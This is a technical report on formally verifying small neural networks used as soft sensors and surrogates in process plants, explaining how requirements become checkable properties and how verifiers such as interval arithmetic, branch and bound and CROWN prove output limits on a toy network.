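# Formal verification and worst-case guarantees for neural networks, and why they are hard to apply to industrial AI

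## Neural networks in process plants, and what it means to verify one

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. The method comes from software engineering. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes how developers of hardware, security protocols and distributed systems already use such proofs, and researchers have since adapted the techniques to neural networks. This report concerns networks used in the process industries, such as chemicals, refining, pharmaceuticals, steel, cement and water treatment, which turn raw materials into products by chemical, physical or biological change. A wrong output from a model in such a plant can spoil a batch, waste fuel or, in a bad case, push equipment towards a dangerous state. A proof that rules out certain wrong outputs is therefore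 appealing, but people disagree about whether plant engineers can make practical use of one.

### What the networks do

The best-established use is the soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity that is hard to measure online from others that are easy to measure. Instruments report temperature, pressure and flow continuously, but a laboratory sample of product quality may arrive only once per eight-hour shift or once a day (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*). The soft sensor supplies estimates between samples. IEEE's overview *Soft Sensors* lists octane number in refining, sheet moisture in papermaking and effluent quality in wastewater treatment as typical targets.

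A soft sensor tends to start as advisory and may later become part of the controls. Lawrence and colleagues report that engineers usually try a linear model first and turn to something more complex only if the linear estimates are poor. They check the model against data held back from training, install it in the plant's control system and watch it for a while. If the estimates stay reasonable, the soft sensor becomes a measuring device in a control loop, where an error in the model can move a valve.

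Other models look for faults and predict when equipment will need maintenance. Kottavalasa and Snidaro (2025), in *Advancing chemical manufacturing processes through data-driven approaches*, describe one that warned of five emergency shutdowns of a compressor in polyethylene production. It was a statistical model with no neural network, as is common in this field.

Surrogates are fast learned models that stand in for slow simulations or optimisers. *Formulating data-driven surrogate models for process optimization* (Misener and Biegler, 2023) sorts them by how much they replace, which may be a whole plant, one unit such as a reactor, or a single physical property inside a unit's equations. At each level, the surrogate may need only a few input variables. A surrogate can violate the conservation of mass or energy when it extrapolates beyond its training data, and an optimiser searching for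 the best operating point is quite likely to make it do so.

Much plant AI only advises the people who run the plant. KEEN, a publicly funded German project with 20 partners, worked on decision support for ammonia plants and batch distillation, and on automatic control of bioreactors and distillation columns. In *AI in Process Industries* (2023), Bortz, Dadhe and colleagues write that reliability is critical in both roles, because an unreliable advisory system produces false alarms and wrong suggestions, while an unreliable controller may react inefficiently or even dangerously. Neural networks are still used less often to control plants directly. Lawrence and colleagues found few trials on physical equipment that used reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and reward. Those few mostly tuned existing controllers or ran on small systems such as connected tanks. *Verification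 of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (2023) examines a network meant to directly control cooling towers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and reports that control engineers are concerned about the lack of safety guarantees.

Research on neural networks for process plants far exceeds their reported industrial use. Of the 534 soft-sensor publications that Lawrence and colleagues classified by method, 87 used deep neural networks, 80 of them with real industrial data, but none reported a deep network in industrial use. Only 13 of the 534 reported industrial use of any method, including four that used support vector machines, three that used partial least squares (a linear technique), and two that used shallow neural networks. Lawrence and colleagues warn that companies may not publish what they run, so these counts probably understate real deployment. Still, they suggest that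 a good part of "industrial AI" may not consist of neural networks.

### How large they are

The neural networks that plants and process engineers use are mostly small. *Application of Artificial Neural Networks to Chemical and Process Engineering* (Cavalcanti, Kozonoe and colleagues, 2021) tabulates published designs, and a selection appears below. The last column gives the activation, the simple nonlinear function that each hidden neuron applies. ReLU, the most common choice in networks that people verify, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves.

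| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons, by layer | Outputs | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction in a stirred tank, for control | 3 | 10 | 1 | tanh |
| Wax output of a gas-to-liquids plant | 4 | 7, 15 | 1 | sigmoid |
| Soft sensor for pH | 5 | 14 | 1 | tanh |
| Moisture of dried coconut | 9 | 4 | 1 | tanh |
| Chemical treatment of wastewater | 4 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | ReLU |
| Phthalic anhydride reactor, for control | 3 | 64, 64 | 1 | ReLU |
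| Choice of catalyst | 51 | 12 | 1 | sigmoid |

The gas-to-liquids network has 171 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while image classifiers commonly have millions. The pH and phthalic anhydride models are recurrent, meaning they feed earlier results back in as they step through time, so they are more complex than they look from their neuron counts. Some networks are larger, particularly those for detecting faults and predicting process drift. One methanol plant model in the same review has five convolutional layers, a type borrowed from image recognition.

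Surrogates in other papers are similar in size. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), a network represents a whole flowsheet for making hydrogen-rich gas with just two inputs, the fraction of natural gas that bypasses the reformer and the ratio of gas to steam. A model of reaction rates in *Machine Learning-Assisted Surrogate Modeling with Multi-Objective Optimization and Decision-Making* (2025) has six inputs, 60 hidden neurons and two outputs. The network chosen for another reformer in *Process flowsheet optimization with surrogate and implicit formulations of a Gibbs reactor* (2023) has four hidden layers of 32 neurons and took 9.5 seconds to train. Two networks for an oil-production riser in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) have 1,801 and 2,851 parameters.

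### Layers of protection

No plant should depend on a single model to stay safe. In a reactor that gives off heat, for example, the basic process control system reads the temperature and adjusts the cooling water. If the temperature climbs anyway, an alarm alerts an operator, who can cut the feed by hand. If it passes a further limit, the safety instrumented system, a separate system of sensors, logic and valves, brings the plant to a safe state, perhaps by closing the feed line. Mechanical devices such as relief valves provide further backup. Engineers design the safety instrumented system to IEC 61511, the process industry's functional-safety standard. Fernández, De Assis and colleagues call this "a long and costly process" in *Towards the Optimization of the Safety Life-Cycle for Safety Instrumented Systems*. Soft sensors, fault detectors and advisory models belong to ordinary control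 and alarms, or to planning, so the safety instrumented system is there to limit the harm from their errors. It does not limit every kind of harm, and a high-temperature shutdown will not rescue a batch of medicine that is slightly out of specification.

### A small network as a function

A trained network is a function *f* that takes one list of numbers and returns another. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds fixed offsets and applies an activation function. After training, nothing about the network is random or hidden. It is hard to analyze only because its many simple steps combine into a complicated function.

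A toy soft sensor will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, a temperature *x*₁ and a flow *x*₂, each scaled so that −1 is the lowest value in the operating domain (the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work) and 1 is the highest. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The hidden layer is the same as the first layer of a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang. Suppose *y* estimates an impurity's concentration, in scaled units, and the real concentration can never exceed 2.5. The engineers then require *y* to be at most 2.5 for every combination of temperature and flow in the operating domain.

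At *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.2, the hidden neurons give 0.7 and 0.3, so *y* = 1.0. If the two inputs are swapped, the second neuron receives −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero, so *y* = 0.7. At *x*₁ = −0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.2, both neurons give zero, so *y* = 0. Within each pattern of neurons on and off, the output is a flat plane, and the planes meet at a crease where the pattern changes. Two neurons allow at most four patterns, while a network with 60 ReLUs allows up to 2⁶⁰, although most of them may never occur.

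### Why testing leaves gaps

The usual way to check a network is to run it on a test set, which is data that was not used in training. Each test checks only one point, so the slope of the network's output may change between points without any test detecting it. The gaps between points widen quickly as inputs are added. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) describes a surrogate for a gas-separation process with six inputs, seven outputs and four hidden ReLU layers. Its test set has 1,292 points, but a regular grid with only four values per input would need 4,096.

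Test data from a running plant cover even less of the input domain than their number suggests. Thebelt, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets*, explain that operators keep to a few conditions known to work, and that good control systems damp the remaining variation. A plant may record measurements every minute for a decade and still have data from only a handful of operating points. Sensors also drift, fail and drop values, so the network can receive input combinations that the plant would never produce. Although a high test score is good evidence about routine operation, it shows little about the rest of the domain.

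The best-known demonstration that a network can fail between test points comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the network gets right. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light in which turning one pixel green makes the network classify the light as green. A soft sensor estimates a quantity rather than choosing a class, so the equivalent failure would be a tiny change in a temperature reading that sends the estimate over a limit.

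### The verification problem

Verification replaces the list of test points with a region. Let *X* be the input region, the set of inputs in question, and let *Y* be the set of acceptable outputs. The problem is to decide whether the following statement is true:

for all *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*.

This statement is the property. A proof of it gives a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every input in the region, however unlikely. In the toy example, *X* is the square in which both inputs run from −1 to 1, and *Y* is every number up to 2.5. *X* is often much smaller, such as a box around one measured point that allows for each instrument's error.

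A verifier, the program that checks whether the property holds, can finish in one of three ways. It may find a proof, which serves as a certificate for that network, region and property. It may find a counterexample, an input in *X* for which the property fails. If the engineers had required *y* to be at most 1.5, the point *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 would be a counterexample because the output there is 2, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. Or the verifier may reach its time limit or run out of ways to refine its analysis before it reaches a conclusion, and a timeout is not evidence that the property is false.

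A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and a complete verifier may take too long to be practical.

The toy network meets the requirement. Its output never exceeds 2, a value it reaches everywhere on the edge where *x*₁ = 1. A person can work this out by hand in a few minutes. A verifier has to establish it with a procedure that also works for networks with hundreds of neurons, where there is no picture to look at.

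Even a valid certificate covers only the function that the network computes. A network that returned zero for every input would meet the toy requirement but be useless as a soft sensor. The gas-separation surrogate's six inputs omit the composition of the feed gas and the condition of the adsorbing material. It therefore makes the same prediction for two plant states that differ only in these, and no proof about its inputs can reveal that the prediction is wrong for one of them.

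### The claim under test

In *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (December 2025), Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues from Helmut Schmidt University, Siemens and the Fraunhofer research organisation describe worst-case guarantees and formal verification, which technical standards such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 often stress, as "not broadly applicable to typical Industrial AI use cases". The paper cites a 2024 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues in support of this view, which is common among people who build AI for industry. It lists condition monitoring, predictive maintenance, resource optimisation, quality assurance and diagnosis as typical applications, and its own case study is a soft sensor for penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation.

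Elsewhere in the same paper, Windmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that many formal verification methods "cannot be applied to complex, data-driven models". This claim about what the tools can handle is hard to reconcile with a network of three inputs and ten hidden neurons. The milder wording is harder to dismiss, because a verifier may run well on a small soft sensor and still be of little use to the plant if nobody can write down the property that matters, or if the proof covers a property that no engineer there asked about.

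## Turning a plant requirement into something a verifier can check

A verifier needs an input region *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, both in numbers, so it cannot check a requirement such as "the soft sensor's estimate must be reliable". *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) describes a workflow, recommended by recent standards on AI and functional safety, for turning such a requirement into one a verifier can check. A functional safety engineer starts from a risk analysis and states what must not happen. A control engineer turns this into a condition on plant quantities, and a formal methods expert writes the condition in the logic or equations that a tool accepts.

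Suppose that hot runs always produce a lot of impurity, so that a low estimate during a hot run could let a bad batch through. The safety engineer (or a process engineer, if only product quality is at stake) asks that the soft sensor never hide this. The control engineer makes it specific: whenever the temperature is in the top tenth of its range, the estimate must be at least 1.5. For the toy network, with inputs scaled from −1 to 1, the formal methods expert then writes:

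for all *x* with 0.8 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 1, *y* ≥ 1.5.

The toy network has this property, since its lowest output in the region is 1.6. If the control engineer had required a minimum of 1.7, a verifier would have returned a counterexample such as *x*₁ = 0.8, *x*₂ = 0, and the engineers would have had to decide whether the network was wrong or the limit too strict. Fink and colleagues expect several rounds of this. They also warn of misunderstandings, because control engineers think in terms of convergence and stability, while formal methods experts use logics that few engineers know.

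### The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), names four properties that developers might want to prove. Its glossary defines them in words, and the formulas below are one way to write them for a network with a single numerical output.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. Take a measured point *p*, a permitted change ε in each input and a tolerance δ. The network is stable at *p* if:

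for all *x* with |*x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every input *i*, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*p*)| ≤ δ.

For a classifier, such as a fault detector, the conclusion becomes *f*(*x*) = *f*(*p*), and researchers call the property local robustness. At *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.2, the toy network's output is 1.0. With ε = 0.1, the output stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so the network is stable there for δ = 0.2. Developers can also fix δ and find the largest ε that works, which is 0.1 for δ = 0.2 at this point.

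Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change. It is most useful when measured for one input at a time. Let *S*ᵢ be the largest value of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all pairs *x*, *x*′ in *X* that differ only in input *i*, and by at most ε. The property to verify is then *S*ᵢ ≤ δ. For the toy network with ε = 0.1, *S*₁ is 0.2 and *S*₂ is 0.1.

Relevance is the ranking of the inputs by their impact on the output. Since *S*₁ > *S*₂, temperature ranks above flow. A verifier could prove that ranking, but a person must still judge whether it makes sense for the process. In a draft of Part 3 of the same standard, on statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges that this judgement is subjective.

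Reachability concerns whether an AI agent can arrive at a given set of states in its environment. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the plant at step *t*, let *g* be a model of how the plant responds to the network's output, and let *U* be the set of unsafe states. The property is:

for every starting state *s*₀ in *X* and every step *t* up to *T*, *s*ₜ is not in *U*, where *s*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*s*ₜ, *f*(*s*ₜ)).

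Reachability therefore needs a model of the plant, while the other properties need only the network. Fink and colleagues also use "reachability" in a narrower sense, for whether the network alone can produce a certain output. To find out whether the network for the cooling towers at CERN could ever command a fan speed in a given range, they use a verifier to try to prove that the speed always lies outside that range. Any counterexample is an input for which the network commands a speed within it.

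### Ranges, if-then rules and monotonicity

The standard's list is open-ended, and some of the most natural requirements for a plant are simpler than those it names. An output range has the form *L* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *U* for all *x* in *X*, where *L* and *U* are now numbers. The toy requirement that *y* be at most 2.5 sets only the upper bound. An if-then property, such as the hot-run rule above, restricts *X* to the inputs that meet its condition.

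Monotonicity means that the output never moves the wrong way when one input rises. For the first input, it reads:

for all *x*, *x*′ in *X* with *x*₁ ≤ *x*₁′ and all other inputs equal, *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).

The toy network has this property for temperature, *x*₁. Its hidden neurons receive *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, which both increase with *x*₁. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, and the network adds the two ReLU outputs, so *y* cannot fall as the temperature rises.

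Flow is different because raising *x*₂ raises one sum and lowers the other. At *x*₁ = 0, the output is |*x*₂|, so the estimate falls from 1 to 0 as the flow rises from −1 to 0, then climbs back to 1 as the flow rises to 1. Whether this is a fault depends on the chemistry. If the impurity is worst at both extremes of flow, the network has the right shape. If more flow always dilutes the impurity, the network has the wrong slope wherever *x*₂ is greater than |*x*₁|, which is a quarter of its operating domain. A verifier can find the slope, but only someone who knows the process can tell which case applies.

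*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists monotonicity in some inputs as a property to require of surrogate networks. Its example of stability has inputs that change by up to 5%.

### The missing specification

Engineers train a network because they cannot write down the function they want. A full requirement for the toy soft sensor would be that *y* is within, say, 0.1 of the true concentration in every state of the plant. To check that, a verifier would need a formula for the true concentration, and if the engineers had one, they would not need the soft sensor. Statistical tests partly avoid this problem. ISO/IEC observe in the draft of Part 3 that test data can express the expected behaviour implicitly, whereas formal methods need someone to specify it first.

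Surrogates are a partial exception, because the simulation they approximate defines the right answer at every point. But that simulation is usually far too complicated to give to a verifier along with the network.

The problem is worst for images and text. Nobody can define a car in terms of pixels, for example. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is often impractical, if not impossible, to state what a network with such inputs should compute, and that this is why verification research has concentrated on local robustness, which needs no such statement. Requirements are easier to state for process networks, because each input to a soft sensor is a physical quantity with a known range, and engineers often know whether increasing it should raise or lower the output. ISO/IEC make the same point about air traffic collision avoidance, where developers can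 state properties for all valid input values because the inputs have meanings.

So engineers can state partial requirements, but output limits are often not worth proving. One line of code after the network can cap the estimate at 2.5, which guarantees the limit without a verifier. A proof would still be mildly useful because it would show that the cap is never needed, and a cap hides a bad estimate without correcting it.

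Monotonicity is more useful to verify, because a cut-off on the estimate can't correct a wrong slope. Suppose that more flow dilutes the impurity, and that a control loop raises the flow whenever the estimate is too high. In the quarter of the domain where the toy network has the wrong slope, raising the flow raises the estimate, so the loop raises the flow again and may continue until the valve is fully open. Testing may well miss this error, because a well-controlled plant produces little data in which the flow varies on its own.

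Before relying on a monotonicity proof, engineers must be sure that the real plant is monotone. Many plants are not monotone over their whole range. For example, the yield of a reaction can rise with temperature and then fall as side reactions take over. A network with a constant output would also pass, so a proof can only supplement a good test score. Still, the proof is worth the effort where an estimate feeds a control loop or an optimiser, because a slope of the wrong sign is a serious fault there and is hard to find by testing.

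### Why a small box fits plants badly

Most verification research studies local robustness, which allows every input to change slightly. This models measurement noise fairly well but broken sensors poorly, because a thermocouple that sticks or drifts changes one input by a large amount and leaves the others unchanged.

In the toy network, the estimate stays between 0.9 and 1.1 throughout the box with ε = 0.05 around *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.2. But if the temperature sensor fails to the bottom of its range, the estimate drops to 0, and if it fails to the top, the estimate rises to 2. If the flow sensor fails, the estimate can range from 1.0 to 1.5. The stability certificate is valid, but it doesn't cover these sensor failures.

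A verifier can also check a region in which one input runs over its full range while the others stay fixed, and such a region is usually easier to analyse because only one input varies. Deciding what to require is hard. If the estimate must hardly change across the full range of temperature readings, the network must nearly ignore temperature, which makes it a poor soft sensor unless other inputs carry enough of the same information to replace a faulty reading. If they don't, a separate check on the sensor is probably the better remedy.

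Boxes also leave out the physical laws that relate readings to each other. A tank might have two feeds of 3 and 2 tonnes an hour and an outlet flow of 5. A box that lets each flow vary by 0.5 contains the point 3.5, 2.5 and 4.5, where 6 tonnes enter each hour and 4.5 leave, which the mass balance rules out at steady state. The states that satisfy the balance exactly form a flat slice through the box, and almost everything else in the box is impossible. Energy balances narrow the possibilities further. A verifier that searches the whole box may return a counterexample that the plant could never produce, and engineers who receive a few of these will probably stop reading them.

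Some care is needed here, because a state that is impossible for the plant may still be a possible set of readings. Three flow meters that are each off by half a tonne could report exactly those numbers. If the property concerns instrument error, the counterexample counts. If it concerns changes in how the plant runs, it does not, and the region should include the balance, perhaps with a small allowance for error. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the general form for a classifier, where ξ(*x*) stands for whatever constraints a realistic input must satisfy:

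for all *x* with ξ(*x*) and within ε of *p*, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*p*).

They add that tools based on automated reasoning generally assume that every input is possible, so somebody has to supply ξ.

### Local certificates and the whole operating domain

A local property covers the neighbourhood of one point, while a global property covers the whole operating domain. ISO/IEC note that developers verify local properties more often because these are easier to specify, but that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples.

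Certifying many points does not close the gap. Suppose a network has six inputs, like the gas-separation surrogate, each scaled from −1 to 1, and the certified boxes have ε = 0.05. Each box spans a twentieth of each input's range, so it fills one part in 64 million of the domain, and ten thousand non-overlapping boxes cover about 0.016% of it. With three inputs, 8,000 boxes of the same size would tile the entire domain. Volume is a harsh measure, since a plant never visits most of its domain, but the certified points usually come from the plant's own records, so the certificates cluster around the few operating conditions where the test data were already good.

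A better approach, where it is affordable, is to let *X* be the whole operating domain and ask once. Output ranges, if-then rules and monotonicity all work this way. Stability needs rewording, because it must now compare every pair of nearby inputs:

for all *x*, *x*′ in *X* that differ by at most ε in each input, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ δ.

The toy network satisfies this with δ = 2ε, and the guarantee covers every operating point. A classifier cannot satisfy a strict version that demands the same class for every nearby pair, because the answer has to change somewhere between "normal" and "fault", and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close.

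*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as a relational property, one that compares several runs of the network. Monotonicity is also relational, while an output range concerns a single run. Whether a property is relational largely determines how easily engineers can give it to a verification tool.

### What VNN-LIB can express

Most verifiers read properties in a text format called VNN-LIB, which the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, also uses. The network comes in a separate file, in ONNX, a common format for trained models. A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property, since proving that a property holds for all *x* in *X* is the same as showing that no *x* in *X* breaks it (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). For the hot-run rule, the file would describe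 an input with 0.8 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 1 for which *y* < 1.5. The verifier proves the rule by showing that no such input exists.

According to Alberti and colleagues, version 1.0 gives each input its own lower and upper limit, allows limits on each output, and can compare one output with the others. This is enough to express output ranges, simple if-then rules, stability around a point and a single stuck sensor. Version 1.0 cannot express monotonicity because it assumes one network that runs once. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no formal syntax definition, so different tools came to read incompatible variants.

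Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A file can now refer to several networks, to networks with several separate inputs and outputs, and to values in hidden layers. It also states which type of number the verifier should assume. To check monotonicity, the user declares the same network twice and asks for two inputs *x* and *x*′ that satisfy all of the following:

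- −1 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ *x*₁′ ≤ 1
- *x*₂ = *x*₂′, with both between −1 and 1
- *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′)

If no such pair exists, the network is monotone in temperature. Marking the second network as a copy of the first lets the verifier reuse results from one on the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make such proofs far more efficient.

Version 2.0 also lets users declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. In an example from Alberti and colleagues, the outputs of two such networks, each with five inputs, must differ by at most 0.125 over the whole domain. A plant that regularly retrains a soft sensor could use such a property to check that the new model's outputs stay close to the old one's. The old network then serves as a complete specification, which is rare, but its errors become part of that specification.

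Users of older tools can get much of this by building the property into the network. To check monotonicity, they merge two copies of the network into one and add a final layer that computes *d* = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*). The property is then *d* ≥ 0. Extra layers can also combine several requirements into one number. For a surrogate with many outputs, Ducoffe computes the largest amount by which any output exceeds its limits. The network passes if this amount is never above zero. ReLUs can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, since max(*a*, *b*) = *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*), so a verifier for ReLU networks can handle these layers without modification. The veriFIRE project used similar encodings for an industrial wildfire detector.

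Layers added in front of the network can exclude unrealistic combinations of inputs. In the tank example, the verifier's inputs become the two feeds and a small imbalance *e*. An added linear layer computes the outlet flow as feed 1 + feed 2 − *e* and passes all three flows to the network. The limits on the feeds and *e* still form a box, but every point in it now corresponds to a state that nearly satisfies the mass balance. An energy balance is harder because it multiplies flows by temperatures, and not every verifier handles products of inputs.

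A front layer can also convert units. Engineers write limits in degrees and tonnes per hour, but the network usually receives scaled numbers, and the scaling often happens in separate code that is not described in the VNN-LIB file. Alberti and colleagues warn that the verifier may then check something other than what the engineer specified. Their platform, CAISAR, lets users write properties in a higher-level language, automatically makes many of the necessary changes to the network, and passes the result to one of nine verification tools.

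As Roy and colleagues point out, merging prevents the verifier from reusing results from one copy on another, and it means the network being analysed is not the file that runs in the plant. Version 2.0 removes the need for many such changes, but only for verifiers that support the relevant features. VNN-LIB's solver database records which features each registered tool supports, by installing the tool and querying it.

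## How a verifier proves a limit on a network's output

A verifier works with a simplified description that covers every value the network can output for a region of inputs, and usually some that it can't, because the region contains infinitely many inputs and the network cannot be run on all of them. If everything in the description is within the limit, the network's outputs must be too. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that analysers of ordinary software, including one that checks C code for aircraft, already work this way. The underlying theory, abstract interpretation, dates from the late 1970s. The method can raise false alarms, because the description may exceed the limit even when the network's outputs do not.

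For the toy soft sensor, with *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, the verifier must prove that *y* is at most 2.5 over the whole operating domain. The true maximum is 2, but the verifier is not given this value. Below, *z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *z*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ are the inputs to the two ReLUs.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, one step at a time:

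- *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1.
- *z*₁ and *z*₂ therefore each lie between −2 and 2.
- ReLU turns negative values into zero, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 2.
- *y* therefore lies between 0 and 4.

The upper limit of 4 is valid but too high to prove the requirement. *h*₁ reaches 2 only if the flow *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ reaches 2 only if the flow is −1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, so it allows both to reach 2 at once. The method is very fast, but in deep networks these errors build up from layer to layer.

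### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

A verifier can keep track of shared inputs by bounding each neuron with a formula instead of a number. The sums *z*₁ and *z*₂ are already simple formulas in *x*₁ and *x*₂, but a ReLU's graph has a bend in it. Suppose a ReLU's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*. If *l* is at least zero, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if *u* is at most zero, it outputs zero. In either case the neuron is stable and the verifier can treat it exactly. If *l* is negative and *u* is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the bent graph between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

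*h* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

With *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, this becomes *h* ≤ *z*/2 + 1. For the two neurons,

*h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1

*h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1

When the verifier adds these, the flow terms cancel:

*y* ≤ *x*₁ + 2

Since *x*₁ is at most 1, *y* is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still too loose to prove the limit, because at *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, each ReLU outputs 1 while its upper line allows 1.5.

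Two more lines, *h* ≥ 0 and *h* ≥ *z*, bound the ReLU from below. With the upper line they form a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. A linear-programming solver can find the largest *y* that all the triangles allow at once, but for the toy network it also returns 3. A better solver would not lower this bound, because the triangles are too loose.

### Branch and bound

Each neuron is exactly linear within each of its two states, active (*z* at least zero) and inactive. Branch and bound therefore splits the problem into cases by neuron state and bounds each case separately, until every case is settled.

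Suppose first that *h*₁ is inactive. Then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = *h*₂, which is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1. This never exceeds 2, so the limit holds in this case.

Now suppose that *h*₁ is active, so that *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ exactly. With the upper line for *h*₂, the limit becomes

*y* ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₂ + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 1

This still reaches 3, at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, so the verifier also splits on *h*₂. If *h*₂ is inactive, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at most 2. If *h*₂ is active, the *x*₂ terms cancel and *y* = 2*x*₁, which is also at most 2.

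Every input belongs to one of these three cases, so *y* never exceeds 2, which proves the requirement. Two neurons have four on-off patterns, but the proof needed only three cases because the first covered two patterns at once. In a large network, the verifier can finish only if it handles most patterns in groups like this.

Which neuron the verifier splits first also matters. Suppose the output were *h*₁ + 3*h*₂ and the limit 6.5. The upper lines alone give a bound of 7. Splitting on *h*₁ lowers the bound to 6 in both cases, which completes the proof. Splitting on *h*₂ leaves the bound at 7 in one case, so the verifier has to split again. The better first choice here is the neuron with the smaller weight, which is not obvious in advance.

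Verifiers use rules of thumb to choose which neuron to split. A common one, BaBSR, gives every unstable neuron a score that quickly estimates how much the limit would improve if that neuron were split. Another, filtered smart branching, takes BaBSR's best few candidates and computes the limits that each split would give. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea of trying out splits before committing to one. Two existing verifiers solved up to 57% more problems with its method.

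### Linear bounds through many layers

With more than one hidden layer, the verifier needs a systematic way to combine the lines. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each of those neurons with one of its lines. For an upper limit on the output, use the upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
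3. Rewrite the result in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of the resulting linear formula. Over a box, this means setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

DeepPoly, another widely used method, belongs to the same family. Both methods need *l* and *u* for every hidden neuron before they can draw that neuron's lines. They compute these values by treating the neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it.

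In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's example network, one neuron in the second hidden layer receives *h*₁ + 3*h*₂. The true maximum of this sum is 6, while interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 8 and the linear method gives 7. The lower limit is zero, so the neuron is stable and adds no further error.

CROWN also handles the smooth activations that many process networks use. For tanh with an input *z* between 0 and 1, the curve lies above the line 0.76*z* and below the line 0.79*z* + 0.07. If the input can be positive or negative, the curve bends upward below zero and downward above it, and CROWN uses lines that pass through one end of the curve and touch it on the other side of zero.

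### Choosing the slopes

For an upper limit on the toy network's output, the line joining the ends of each ReLU's graph is the best choice. For a lower limit there are many candidates, since any line *h* ≥ α*z* with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph. The hot-run rule, which requires *y* to be at least 1.5 whenever *x*₁ is between 0.8 and 1, shows how much the choice can matter. In that region *z*₁ and *z*₂ each range from −0.2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. If both lines have the same slope,

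*y* ≥ α(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + α(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2α*x*₁ ≥ 1.6α

With α = 0, the value in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example, the verifier can prove only that *y* is at least 0. Raising α to 1 raises this lower bound to 1.6, which is the true minimum and proves the rule without splitting.

CROWN sets the slopes with a quick rule. A later version, α-CROWN, improves them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts each slope slightly to raise the limit. If both slopes start at 0.5, the first limit is 0.8, and the ascent raises it until both slopes reach 1. The slopes at every step give a valid limit, so the verifier can safely stop early.

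Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Fast and Complete* that α-CROWN can give tighter limits than linear programming, even though a linear-programming solver finds the exact optimum for its triangles. The solver has to take the limits *l* and *u* for each neuron as fixed, whereas in α-CROWN, better slopes in early layers also narrow the range of later neurons, which makes their triangles smaller. α-CROWN also suits graphics processors, where it can run ten to a hundred times faster than a linear-programming solver.

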